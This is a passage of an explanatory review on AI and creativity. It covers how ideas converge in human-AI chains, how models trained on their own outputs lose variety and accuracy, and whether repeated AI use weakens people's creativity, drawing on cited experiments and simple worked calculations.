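A chain that starts at A has a 90% chance of still being at A after one round, so the drift is easy to miss. After 20 rounds, the chance of being at A is 23%, compared with 15% for a chain that starts at B, so the starting point makes little difference by then.

Even in the long run, though, two chains picked at random show different motifs about 28% of the time. This is less variety than at the start if half the chains began with A and half with B (50%), but more if they all began with A (0%). Repeated reuse can therefore increase collective diversity when the starting material is very uniform. Geng and colleagues similarly say that rephrasing can raise or lower diversity, depending on the starting sentence and the settings.

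It is less clear whether AI models have a prior in Griffiths and Kalish's sense. Perez and colleagues measured attractors partly to avoid assuming that they do. The two-motif calculation doesn't need a prior. It assumes only that each output depends on the one before and that the probabilities stay the same. Even then, where a chain ends may depend on where it starts. The Qwen chain that alternates between "begin" and "start" will never leave those two sentences, so a chain with a different opening sentence could end somewhere else.

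### When people restore variety

Ideas can also converge when they pass along a chain of people. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) asked 844 people for creative uses of everyday objects, such as a tyre or a shoe. In the control group, each person first saw the six latest ideas from earlier participants. Other groups also saw ideas from ChatGPT. The chains restarted after every 20 answers.

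The control group's ideas grew more alike, as the distance between the ideas' embeddings fell by 0.39 points per answer on a 100-point scale. When people saw many AI ideas, the trend was 0.53 to 0.57 points per answer higher, enough to cancel the decline. Seeing a few AI ideas did not change the trend. No amount made people's ideas more creative, as measured by a model trained to predict human ratings.

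Doshi and Hauser found that AI ideas made stories more alike, but they compared people who had AI ideas with people who wrote alone. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared people who had AI ideas with people who were already copying one another, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Their AI ideas came from a list that ChatGPT had produced in advance, and the participants' answers never went back into the model. ChatGPT was a source of outside material, and ideas from people outside the chain might have worked just as well.

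In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) compared three networks, one with only people, one with only GPT-4o and one with both. Each network was a grid of 25 positions. In each of 25 rounds, the participant at every position chose a neighbour's story and elaborated on it, so stories written by GPT-4o could become inputs for later ones. All three networks started with the same story, in which a man called John cannot find his door key because his cat is playing with it inside.

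The AI-only stories were the most varied at first, but their diversity score then fell by 0.034. The mixed network's score rose by 0.098 and ended up the highest. GPT-4o tended to replace John and his key with dreams and outer space, whereas people kept the original characters and objects. Shiiku and colleagues think the mixed network became more varied because it combined these two tendencies.

Averaged over all 25 rounds, the AI-only stories were still slightly more varied than the mixed network's (0.880 against 0.860). Raters also gave them 3.57 out of 5 for creativity, compared with 2.33 for the mixed network and 2.48 for people alone. Each condition had 625 contributions, which matches a single network of 25 positions run for 25 rounds, so a second run might have ended differently.

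A larger follow-up with 1,363 people and 7,865 AI bots makes chance a less likely explanation. *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity* again reports falling diversity in AI-only networks, while mixed networks of people and AI had the highest diversity and high creativity. People also wrote more varied stories in mixed networks than in human-only ones. Combining different AI models, such as GPT and Claude, gave only part of the benefit of mixing people and AI.

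Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested whether it matters where in the process people step in. They divided story writing into a chain of stages: a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision, each done by a different participant. Some chains used only people and others only GPT-4 Turbo. In the rest, people did one kind of work and the AI did everything else. Each condition had about 24 chains, spread over four writing prompts.

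Raters gave the all-AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the all-human stories 4.35. Diversity, measured as embedding distance from other stories written to the same prompt, was only 0.19 for the AI stories and 0.53 for the human ones. The chains with both fell in between:

| What people did | Diversity of final stories | Change since the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 0.358 | −0.04 |
| Wrote the draft | 0.278 | −0.08 |
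| Reviewed | 0.214 | Similar to all-AI chains |
| Revised | 0.401 | +0.23 |

People added variety when they supplied content, but not when they only commented on it, because the AI revisers rarely took up their suggestions. First versions were about equally varied whether people had planned or drafted them, but the AI's revisions removed more variety from the stories people had drafted. Human revisers added the most variety, partly because no AI changed the text after them. They also stepped in twice, while planners did so once.

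Li and colleagues recommend human planning because it adds variety while keeping creativity at the AI's level, but the evidence on creativity is weaker than this suggests. After correction for multiple comparisons, the stories people planned did not differ significantly in creativity from the all-AI or all-human stories. The study also used an older model with a fixed random seed and a low temperature, which may have made the AI stories unusually alike. A rerun with more randomness produced more varied stories, but they were still less varied than people's.

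The two story experiments had opposite results on whether people or AI models preserve a story's plot. In the grid, people kept the plot and GPT-4o abandoned it. In the writing chains, people removed or transformed parts of the plot, while GPT-4 Turbo mostly paraphrased and added detail. The instructions may explain the difference, because participants in the grid had to add their own details and ideas, whereas revisers in the writing chains worked from a reviewer's comments.

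The experiments also differ on whether a mixture of people and AI produces more varied work than people alone. The mixed grid ended up more varied than the human-only grid, but the all-human writing chains were more varied than any mixed chain. The shared starting story probably matters, because people who stay close to John and his key will write more similar stories than people who invent their own plots.

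### Selection, goals and outside material

Most of these chains pass on whatever comes out of the previous round. When people reuse AI outputs in practice, they choose what to build on, often have a goal, and can draw on material from outside the loop. An experiment without these features can show a model's tendencies, but not how quickly a whole culture would converge.

When a task has a goal, a loss of variety can make the goal harder to reach. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), players guessed a hidden word, and each guess was scored by how close it was in meaning. After every ten guesses, only the best one passed to the next player. Groups of Gemini agents tended to get stuck, guessing words near the hint in 99% of rounds. Their average best score was 65, compared with 73 for groups that mixed Gemini and GPT-5.1 and 88 for groups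 that mixed people and Gemini.

In a typical AI-only game, 37% of the guesses were unique, compared with 58% in mixed groups. But variety also fell over time in the human and mixed groups, probably because they were closing in on the answer. Convergence is useful when there is a right answer to find, but a short story has none, so these scores are weak evidence of whether mixed groups would write better fiction.

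Real users choose which images to reuse on Artbreeder, a website where people use AI to make new images out of one another's. For *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026) collected 130,882 images from 368 events that each began with a single image. They report that the images became simpler and moved towards common themes, such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture.

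The measured effects are tiny, though. An image one standard deviation further down the chain of remixes was only 0.038 standard deviations closer to the images it came from, and there was no clear change in novelty with depth. The claim about common themes comes from looking through the images, not from a statistical test. The convergence is much weaker than in the image and caption loops, although the two studies measured it differently.

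The images users liked also differed slightly from the ones they reused. An image one standard deviation more novel than average got about 4% more likes but about 1% fewer remixes. More complex images also got fewer remixes, perhaps because simple images are easier to modify. The organisers had asked participants to keep some aspect of the original, which may have discouraged them from choosing the strangest images.

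Selection can change a loop's long-run output without making it much more varied. In the two-motif example, suppose that people are twice as likely to reuse an image of A as an image of B. If A's share of the images is a, selection changes it to 2a / (1 + a) before each round. The long-run share of A rises from 17% to about 80%, so the motif people prefer overtakes the one the model favours. But the chance that two images show different motifs rises only from 28% to 31%, because most images still show the same motif.

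Outside material has a larger effect. If 10% of the images in each round come from people who ignore the loop and use both motifs equally, the long-run share of A is about 33%, and two images differ 44% of the time, compared with 28% without outside material. The numbers are invented, but they show why a closed loop could greatly exaggerate the convergence in a culture where people still take photographs, travel and read old books.

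AI can itself be the source of outside material. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that included three AI agents in the first generation of players in a problem-solving task. The agents introduced a counterintuitive strategy that only 1 in 600 people found alone, and it survived through four later all-human generations. People had a reason to keep the strategy because it solved the task better than the obvious ones, an advantage that an unusual metaphor may not have.

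The same review notes that almost all the evidence on AI and creativity concerns individuals or pairs using a single tool. It calls for experiments with many people and many models over several rounds that vary the ratio of people to models and how they are connected.

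## What happens to a model trained on its own outputs?

A model trained only on its own outputs loses variety and accuracy over successive generations. If developers keep the original human data and add the outputs to it, the decline is much slower and sometimes does not happen. Researchers disagree about which kinds of decline count as model collapse. Unlike the loops of captions and stories described above, retraining changes the model itself, so everyone who uses it afterwards gets the narrower version.

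### How resampling removes variety

The simplest example is a model that generates a single number, such as the length of a story. The model draws this number from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the average squared distance from the mean. In each generation, a developer draws n lengths from the current curve and fits a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. These are the sample's mean, x̄, and the lengths' average squared distance from x̄.

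That variance tends to be slightly too small, because x̄ sits in the middle of the sample and the lengths are closer to it than to the true mean. For any sample:

Σ(xᵢ − μ)² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² + n(x̄ − μ)²

The left side averages nσ². The last term averages σ², because the mean of n lengths has a variance of σ²/n. That leaves (n − 1)σ² for the middle term, and dividing by n gives:

expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

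With 100 lengths per generation, the model keeps 99% of its variance each time. After 100 generations, it has about 37% of its original variance (0.99¹⁰⁰), and after 500 it has less than 1%.

As the variance shrinks, the mean drifts randomly, and the two effects balance exactly. If a hundred developers each ran a separate chain for long enough, each final model would produce almost the same length every time, but the hundred lengths would be about as spread out as the original ones. Separate models can therefore together preserve the variety that each one loses. Models that learn from one another's outputs would lose some of this protection. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few researchers have studied the long-term effects of such exchanges.

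Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the shrinkage on average, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still falls to zero with probability 1. This happens because the changes multiply. Suppose the variance rises by 30% in half of the generations and falls by 30% in the other half. The average change is zero, but one rise and one fall together leave 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91 of the variance, and 50 of each leave less than 1%. The average across many chains of models doesn't fall because the variance grows enormously in a few of them.

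*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the typical chain matters more than the average across chains, because a developer of large models can afford to run only one. In the maximum likelihood example, the typical chain keeps about 13% of its variance after 100 generations, compared with an average of 37%.

Motifs disappear in a similar way. If 1% of a model's stories feature a lighthouse, a sample of 200 stories has a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of containing none. A model trained only on that sample would never write about a lighthouse, and neither would later models trained on its outputs. In the two-motif image loop above, a lost motif could come back because the model was unchanged and could still produce it.

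The chance that two stories have different motifs is also multiplied by 1 − 1/n each generation. Two stories from the new model trace back to the same story in the sample with probability 1/n, in which case they must match. Otherwise they differ as often as before. Geneticists use the same formula for genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants in a small population. Without mutation or migration, one variant eventually replaces all the others, and each variant's chance of doing so equals its original share. A lighthouse motif with a 1% share would therefore have a 1% chance of becoming the only motif.

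Real training sets contain trillions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, so 1/n is negligible for anything common, but rare material is more easily lost. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the time a chain of models takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. A dialect word that appears three times would last about a thousandth as long as one that appears 3,000 times.

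Shumailov and colleagues list two causes of loss besides random sampling, and neither shrinks as the sample grows. The model may be unable to represent the data, as when a single bell curve has to describe data with two peaks. The training procedure may also fail to find the best fit.

The way people generate the outputs also matters. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes this with a number λ between 0 and 1. A λ of 1 means sampling faithfully from the model, and lower values mean staying closer to its most typical outputs, which usually look better. For a bell curve, each generation multiplies the expected variance by λ. With λ at 0.8, about 11% of the variance remains after ten generations, even with unlimited data. Favoring typical outputs probably explains more of the rapid decline in experiments than random sampling does.

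### The experiments that raised the alarm

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens for each block. They trained the next model on these continuations and repeated the process for up to nine generations.

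The researchers measured performance by perplexity. Training on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34, which means the model was as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it had to choose among 34 equally likely ones. Training on generated text raised perplexity again. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance degraded only slightly.

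Later generations of the model produced more text to which the original model would have assigned a high probability, but also some text that the original would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

This result is weaker evidence of an approaching disaster than the jackrabbit example suggests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that in an earlier version of Shumailov and colleagues' paper, perplexity rose at first, then settled at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. Shumailov and colleagues also generated the text with beam search, which favors highly probable sequences and so removes much of the unusual material before training starts.

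Alemohammad and colleagues trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on 70,000 photographs of faces and a diffusion model on 60,000 handwritten digits. They then trained each new model only on images generated by the previous one. They measured quality as the share of generated images that looked close to real ones, and diversity as the share of real images that had a close match among the generated ones.

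With faithful sampling, both scores fell, and the digits were illegible by the tenth generation. With λ at 0.8, the digits stayed legible, but all examples of each digit came to look the same, and the diversity score fell to zero.

In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) measured variety in language directly. They fine-tuned OPT-350M on human-written news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories, then trained five more generations, each a fresh copy of OPT-350M fine-tuned on text from the one before. The table shows how varied the text was in wording (the percentage of three-word sequences that were unique), sentence structure and meaning.

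| | Human text | Generation 1 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries: wording | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| News summaries: sentence structure | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| News summaries: meaning | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Abstracts: wording | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| Abstracts: sentence structure | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| Abstracts: meaning | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| Stories: wording | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
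| Stories: sentence structure | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| Stories: meaning | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the decline is greatest for creative tasks. This holds for sentence structure, where stories lost 54% of their variety between the first and sixth generations, but not for wording, where stories lost 13% and abstracts lost 39%. More than four fifths of the stories' total loss in variety of wording occurred by the first generation, which learned only from human stories. Most of that loss must therefore come from the small model and the sampling settings rather than recycling.

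The stories' wording became more repetitive, but their variety of meaning hardly changed, so they didn't clearly cover fewer subjects. However, Guo and colleagues also noticed that sentences fitted together less well over the generations, and a story that jumps between subjects can score highly for variety of meaning.

### Adding data instead of replacing it

In most of these experiments, each generation's outputs replaced the previous training data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) argues that real training sets grow instead. Meta trained its first Llama models on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, presumably with human and AI text accumulating together.

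Researchers trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new set of stories of the same size, and the next model trained either on that set alone or on all the stories so far, including the originals. The error on test stories rose at every model size when models trained only on the newest set, but stayed the same or fell when they trained on all the stories.

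The larger training set was only part of the explanation. When the researchers replaced the data but generated enough new stories to match the accumulated set in size, the models still got worse, though more slowly. The "original" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows that small models can retain what larger models wrote, but it is weaker evidence about whether they can retain the odder things that people write.

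Accumulation worked less well for images of faces. Models trained with replacement ended up producing a single face. Those trained with accumulation still produced men and women but no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses and accessories, and their test error rose slowly.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a limit on the error for linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. A simplified version, with one unknown number w, shows why the limit exists. The first model estimates w from a batch of noisy human measurements. Each later batch consists of the latest model's estimate plus fresh noise, and eₙ is the average noise in batch n. If each batch replaces the last, then:

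ŵₙ = ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ

Each generation adds the same amount of expected squared error, so if the first model's is c, the nth model's is nc.

If the data accumulate, the first n − 1 batches average ŵₙ₋₁ and the newest averages ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ, so the next estimate is:

ŵₙ = [(n − 1) ŵₙ₋₁ + (ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ)] / n = ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ / n

The older data dilute the new error to 1/n of its size, or 1/n² when squared. The expected squared error is therefore:

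c (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, no matter how many terms are added. In the full theorem, c = σ²d / (T − d − 1), where T is the number of examples per generation, d is the number of inputs and σ² is the variance of the noise.

| Expected squared error, as a multiple of c | 10 generations | 100 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each batch replaces the last | 10 | 100 | No limit |
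| Replacement, with a larger synthetic batch each time | About 2.9 | About 5.2 | No limit |
| Batches accumulate | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

The theorem is of little use for studying variety, because it assumes the noise has the same variance in every generation, so the outputs around the line cannot become more alike. But similar arithmetic applies to motifs if each model copies its training data faithfully. With 100 stories per generation, an accumulating pool would keep more than 99% of its original variety indefinitely.

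Dilution works because random errors point in different directions and partly cancel, but a bias doesn't cancel. Suppose each model writes about lighthouses only half as often as its training data do. With replacement, the lighthouse's share after nine rounds is 0.2% of what it was. With accumulation, it is still 35%, but it keeps falling without levelling off, and reaches 11% after 99 rounds. Keeping the old stories keeps the lighthouse in the data, though later models might hardly ever mention it. The missing glasses in the face experiment fit this pattern.

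*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions, and that stability also depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the training set grows.

### Why researchers disagree about whether models collapse

In 28 papers on model collapse, Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions:

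| What counts as collapse | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| The average error on real data rises catastrophically | Accuracy |
| The average error rises at all, compared with training on real data alone | Accuracy |
| The average error grows without limit over the generations | Accuracy |
| The variance of the outputs shrinks towards zero | Variety |
| Whole groups of real examples disappear or blur together | Variety |
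| Rare examples disappear | Variety |
| The model produces material unlike anything in the real data | False content |
| Extra data no longer improves the model at the usual rate | Value of more data |

Two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same graph. Alemohammad and colleagues kept all the real photographs of faces in the training data and added a growing pool of synthetic ones. The distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the distance had increased, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the levelling off as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

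The regression result has the same ambiguity. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. Ten batches of human measurements would give an error of about 0.1c, whereas one human batch and nine synthetic ones give 1.55c, about 15 times as large. The model has collapsed by that definition, even though its error has an upper limit.

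The papers also mix definitions of collapse. Shumailov and colleagues define early collapse as the loss of rare examples and late collapse as convergence to a distribution that barely resembles the original. Their theorem for bell curves shows that the average distance from the original grows without limit, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this happens because the mean drifts away from its original value, not because rare examples vanish. The variance collapses too, but this adds only a limited amount to the distance.

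Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic assumptions, mainly that developers delete their old data. Two of them, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation experiments, so they are partly defending their own result. The group accepts that rare examples are at risk, and thinks the loss of diversity deserves more attention than catastrophic failure.

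Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) challenge the optimists most directly in *Strong Model Collapse*. They show that mixing in real data does not generally restore the benefit of larger training sets unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. According to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), they show that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress.

An average of people's heights shows how such a small share could have this effect. If 0.1% of the measurements are 10 centimetres too high, the average will be 0.1 millimetres too high. Measuring a million more people in the same way removes the random error but not the 0.1 millimetres. The average stops getting more accurate, but it is already accurate enough for almost anyone. A 0.1% share of synthetic data is therefore less harmful than it sounds, unless those data are badly wrong. Dohmatob and colleagues also found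 that larger models are generally harmed more when the synthetic data differ significantly from the real data, so using a larger model doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

Strong collapse and the accumulation result can both be true. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether errors grow over the generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether more data can remove an error that is already there. A model's performance could hold steady from one generation to the next yet fail to improve with ten times as much data.

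### Choosing which outputs to keep

Developers rarely train on everything a model produces, and people tend to post only the outputs they like. This selection can raise quality while speeding up the loss of variety. Suppose that 60% of a model's metaphors are typical and 40% are unusual, and that people keep typical ones twice as often as unusual ones. The next model learns from a set that is 75% typical. After five rounds, 98% are typical. The average rating rises each round because more of the metaphors are the kind people prefer.

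Ferbach and colleagues studied this situation in a 2024 paper cited by *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026). According to the title of their paper, models that train on curated versions of their own outputs "provably optimize human preferences". That should improve ratings, but it doesn't protect outputs that people like slightly less. Peschl's worry about training on answers that users liked, mentioned at the start, is about the same process.

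Human data can stop this trend. In this example, the typical share would settle at about 72% if half of each training set were human metaphors in the original proportions.

Two experiments show that selection can reduce variety. Alemohammad and colleagues found that sampling closer to typical images maintained quality but made diversity fall faster. When Guo and colleagues used an automatic filter to discard the 20% of synthetic stories with the least acceptable grammar, the decline in diversity became much worse. They suggest that quality filters favor common, less inventive text. For example, a story told in sentence fragments could fail such a test because of its distinctive style.

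Guo and colleagues also added fresh human stories, roughly one for every four synthetic ones, but this barely slowed the decline. Alemohammad and colleagues had more success with images, where enough fresh data in every generation kept quality and diversity stable. A modest amount of synthetic data even helped, because it passed on information from real images that earlier models were trained on. But the more selective the sampling, the less synthetic data a model could use before its performance suffered.

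Checking whether an output is correct differs from asking whether people like it, because the check can bring in information that the model doesn't have. Suppose a model gets 60% of its sums right, and a checker accepts 95% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 57 correct ones and 4 wrong ones, so 93% of the next model's training data is correct. If the checker made the same mistakes as the model, it would accept the wrong answers too and add no information.

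The full title of Feng and colleagues' paper *Beyond Model Collapse* says that scaling up with synthesized data "requires verification". Verification doesn't have to make answers more alike, since ten different proofs of a theorem can all pass. But it can't bring back a kind of proof that the model has stopped producing. Stories can't be checked for correctness the way proofs can, so a developer who wants better ones has to select them by taste, which again puts variety at risk.

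### How much human data is enough?

Research from 2026 mostly concerns how much human data a model needs, and the findings vary widely. Caswell (2026), in *The internet is full of AI slop*, reports research suggesting that even tiny amounts of real data may prevent models from degrading. By contrast, *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that small, fixed proportions of human data are not enough, and that more is needed than earlier work implied.

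Studies of diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, are also divided. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows a model staying stable when 90% of each generation's data is fresh. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that truncation error alone is enough to make a model drift away from the real data. It also lists earlier studies in which a small share of synthetic data did serious damage, and others in which mixing in real data reduced or prevented collapse.

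*Model collapse is avoidable even as real data vanishes*, a November 2026 paper on bell curves cited in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026), covers the other extreme. The first example in this section shows how the claim in its title can hold. The loss per generation there was 1/n, where n is the sample size, so a larger sample means a smaller loss. If the sample starts at 100 and doubles every generation, the losses are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on. They add up to about 2%, even if no human data remain after the first generation. This works only if the samples are faithful. If each model produces too many typical outputs, a larger sample reproduces that bias more precisely.

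There may be no single safe percentage of human data. A model that samples faithfully, learns from a fast-growing dataset and has a good checker could manage with little, while one that favours typical outputs would need a lot.

It is also hard to know how much human data a training set contains, because AI text on the web is rarely labelled. *SynthSentry* (2026) observes that studies of collapse describe how it unfolds but offer no way to decide whether an unlabelled collection is safe to use. Watermarks, hidden patterns that identify AI output, could help separate it from human data. But Alemohammad and colleagues warn that if watermarked outputs end up in the training data anyway, repeated training could amplify the patterns.

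Some developers now use synthetic data on purpose. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a fully synthetic recipe for training language models. Unlike scraping a model's unsorted outputs off the web, this approach lets the developer control what goes in and ask for variety. There is also demand for text that is certain to be written by humans. 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are buying up used books in bulk"), published in July 2026, reports orders of 1,000 to a million books and a fivefold rise in booksellers' sales within months. Old books were written before chatbots existed, though companies may also want them for their quality or subject matter.

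### Can test scores rise while variety falls?

Frontier models, the most capable ones from the leading companies, are unlikely to collapse into gibberish. That would happen only if a developer threw away its older data, trained on unfiltered outputs for several generations, and released the result without noticing the gibberish. A developer that noticed could go back to an earlier model and its data.

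The gradual loss of rare material is a more realistic risk, because accumulation protects against random errors better than against a consistent preference for typical outputs, which preference tuning and quality filters can both create. The size of this loss in frontier models is unknown, because none of these experiments measured it there. Their language models had at most 350 million parameters.

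Ordinary tests could easily miss the loss of knowledge about obscure subjects. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 questions in a test concern such subjects. An old model answers 800 questions correctly, including 8 of the obscure ones, and its successor answers 830 correctly but none of the obscure ones. The score has risen from 80% to 83%, even though the new model does worse on obscure subjects.

A model can lose variety in creative work without getting any answer wrong, since most tests grade one output at a time. The legible but nearly identical digits are the clearest experimental case. In Guo and colleagues' story experiment, wording and sentence structure became less varied over six generations while perplexity fell from 14.1 to 2.7, which would normally look like an improvement. Perplexity probably fell partly because the text had become easier to predict. A developer could detect the problem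 by generating many answers to the same request and comparing them with a similar number of human answers, as Yang and colleagues did for fan fiction.

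## Does a person's own creativity weaken with repeated AI use?

Experiments so far have not shown that AI use causes a lasting decline in people's own creativity, but none has run long enough to rule it out. In one experiment, after students used ChatGPT for five days, their unaided ideas were about as good as those of students who had worked without it. A month later, the ChatGPT group's ideas were still somewhat more similar to one another than the other group's were. Some shorter experiments found worse performance within minutes of AI help, which is too soon for a skill to have decayed.

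People supply much of the outside material that keeps the recycling loops described above from narrowing. If repeated AI use weakened people's creativity, they would supply less of it.

### The arguments for atrophy

Aru points out that painters learn to handle a brush through long practice, which builds up sequences of activity in loops between the brain's cortex and the basal ganglia, deeper structures involved in learning skills. A chatbot can do some of the creative work that people using a notebook or whiteboard have to do themselves. Aru is less concerned that adults will lose skills they already have than that children and students might never develop them.

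Aru's other two arguments don't depend on people losing skill. One is that many people using the same tools will have similar ideas, and experiments on single rounds of AI help largely support this. The other is that people who use AI put less of their own knowledge and experience into the work. For example, a songwriter who asks a chatbot for a verse about leaving home may get a good one, but it won't mention the bus station where her brother saw her off.

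People do seem to feel this difference. SmarterArticles' *AI Helped You Make It* (2026) describes research at the University of Essex in which 651 people each thought of one thing they had made alone and one they had made with AI. They rated how far each "contains love" on a seven-point scale, and the average was 5.60 for work made alone and 3.92 for work made with AI. They also found the AI-assisted work less authentic and less enjoyable to make. If people enjoy creative work less, they may do less of it and so get less practice. But some of the gap may come from the kind of work, since someone might write a wedding speech alone and use AI for a company newsletter.

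León-Domínguez bases his argument on cognitive offloading, which he told Dolan can be useful because it frees the mind for more complex thinking. But he worries that a chatbot can do the complex thinking too, and he compares this to trying to get good at basketball without playing. He is most concerned about adolescents, who need mental effort to develop these abilities. George, Baskar and Srikaanth argue more broadly that reliance on technology weakens thinking, but this gives little reason to expect a chatbot to affect creativity in particular.

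Gupta and Shabista (2026), in *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis*, turn the worry into something researchers could test. They predict that over two years, heavy users of creative AI tools will show larger declines in unaided divergent thinking than light users, after allowing for differences in their starting scores. They suggest four reasons:

- People get less practice at coming up with ideas.
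- They become less comfortable with the uncertain early stages of a project.
- They credit the AI for their successes and lose confidence in themselves.
- They get worse at telling good ideas from bad ones.

People whose skills have weakened also have more reason to use AI, which could weaken their skills further. Gupta and Shabista acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the hypothesis directly.

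### Do search engines and satellite navigation offer a fair comparison?

Gupta and Shabista rely heavily on research about earlier technologies. They cite a 2011 study by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, which found that people who expect to look something up later remember it less well but better remember where to find it. This is a change in what people choose to store, and it does not show that their memory has weakened. Someone who no longer memorises phone numbers could probably still learn one. Similarly, a writer with a chatbot might put less effort into inventing plots without losing the ability to invent them.

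Satellite navigation is a closer parallel, because researchers have tested how well people find their way without it. Gupta and Shabista report that Dahmani and Bohbot found a steeper decline in spatial memory among people who used GPS more over three years, even after allowing for initial differences. But the participants chose how much to use GPS, so people whose sense of direction was already getting worse may have turned to it more.

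The tasks also differ in that a driver following turn-by-turn directions makes few decisions about the route, while a writer using AI may reject most of its suggestions and rewrite the rest. The comparison is therefore much better suited to people who publish whatever the chatbot produces than to those who question and revise its output.

Calculators are a more reassuring precedent. Gupta and Shabista cite a 1986 meta-analysis by Hembree and Dessart, which found no significant harm to pupils' computation skills when teachers integrated calculators carefully into lessons. Later research linked heavy reliance on calculators to weaker mental arithmetic. These findings suggest that a tool's effect on a skill depends on how much practice people still get.

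Gupta and Shabista also point to a decline in American students' scores on a standard creativity test since 1990. AI chatbots cannot explain this decline, because the analysis dates from 2011, more than a decade before ChatGPT. Scores can fall for other reasons, so it is risky to blame AI for any future decline without a comparison group.

### What would have to be true for skill to decline?

The arguments about skill all assume that it fades without practice and that AI takes some of the practice away. A simple equation makes this explicit. It is only an illustration, and none of these authors proposes it:

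next skill = (1 − d) × skill + p × (1 − a)

Here d is the share of skill that fades in each period, p is the gain from doing all of one's own creative work, and a is the share of that work handed to AI. Skill stops changing when the loss, d × skill, equals the gain, p × (1 − a), which gives:

long-run skill = p × (1 − a) / d

If d and p are both 0.1, a person who does all of the work ends up with a skill of 1, while a person who hands over half ends up with 0.5. Someone who starts at 1 and hands over half would decline gradually, reaching 0.67 after ten periods. If they then stopped using AI, their skill would climb back to 0.89 after another ten. So even if AI use does cause atrophy, the equation gives no reason to expect permanent damage.

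The equation also leaves out ways in which AI could help. If AI lets someone write twice as many stories while still doing half the work on each, that person gets as much practice as before. People may also learn from what the AI does. If the work they hand over teaches them half as much as doing it themselves, handing over half their work would reduce long-run skill to 0.75 instead of 0.5.

Creativity is also more than one skill. Mikeda argues in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* that routine AI use redistributes mental effort instead of simply reducing it. In her account, people put more effort into anticipating what their AI partner will do and controlling the surface of the work, but get less support for judging originality. Repeated AI use could therefore improve a person's editing while weakening their ability to invent.

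Researchers have measured skill itself by testing people after they stop using AI. The experiments below do not estimate d or p for creative work. They also do not measure a in daily life, because the researchers decide who gets AI help and for how long. Without these values, it is hard to know what a short experiment can show. With the numbers above, handing over half of one's work for five days would reduce skill by about 20% if each period is a day, but by less than 1% if each period is a month. A week-long experiment could detect a 20% decline but would almost certainly miss one of less than 1%.

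### Tests within minutes of AI help

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people worked with or without GPT-4o and then did a similar task alone. In the first, 460 people had two minutes to think of creative uses for each of three objects, such as a tyre or a pair of trousers. One group saw seven AI-generated ideas for each object, another saw seven strategies based on a standard brainstorming checklist, and the rest got no help. Everyone then played the computer game Snake for a minute before thinking of uses for a new object without AI.

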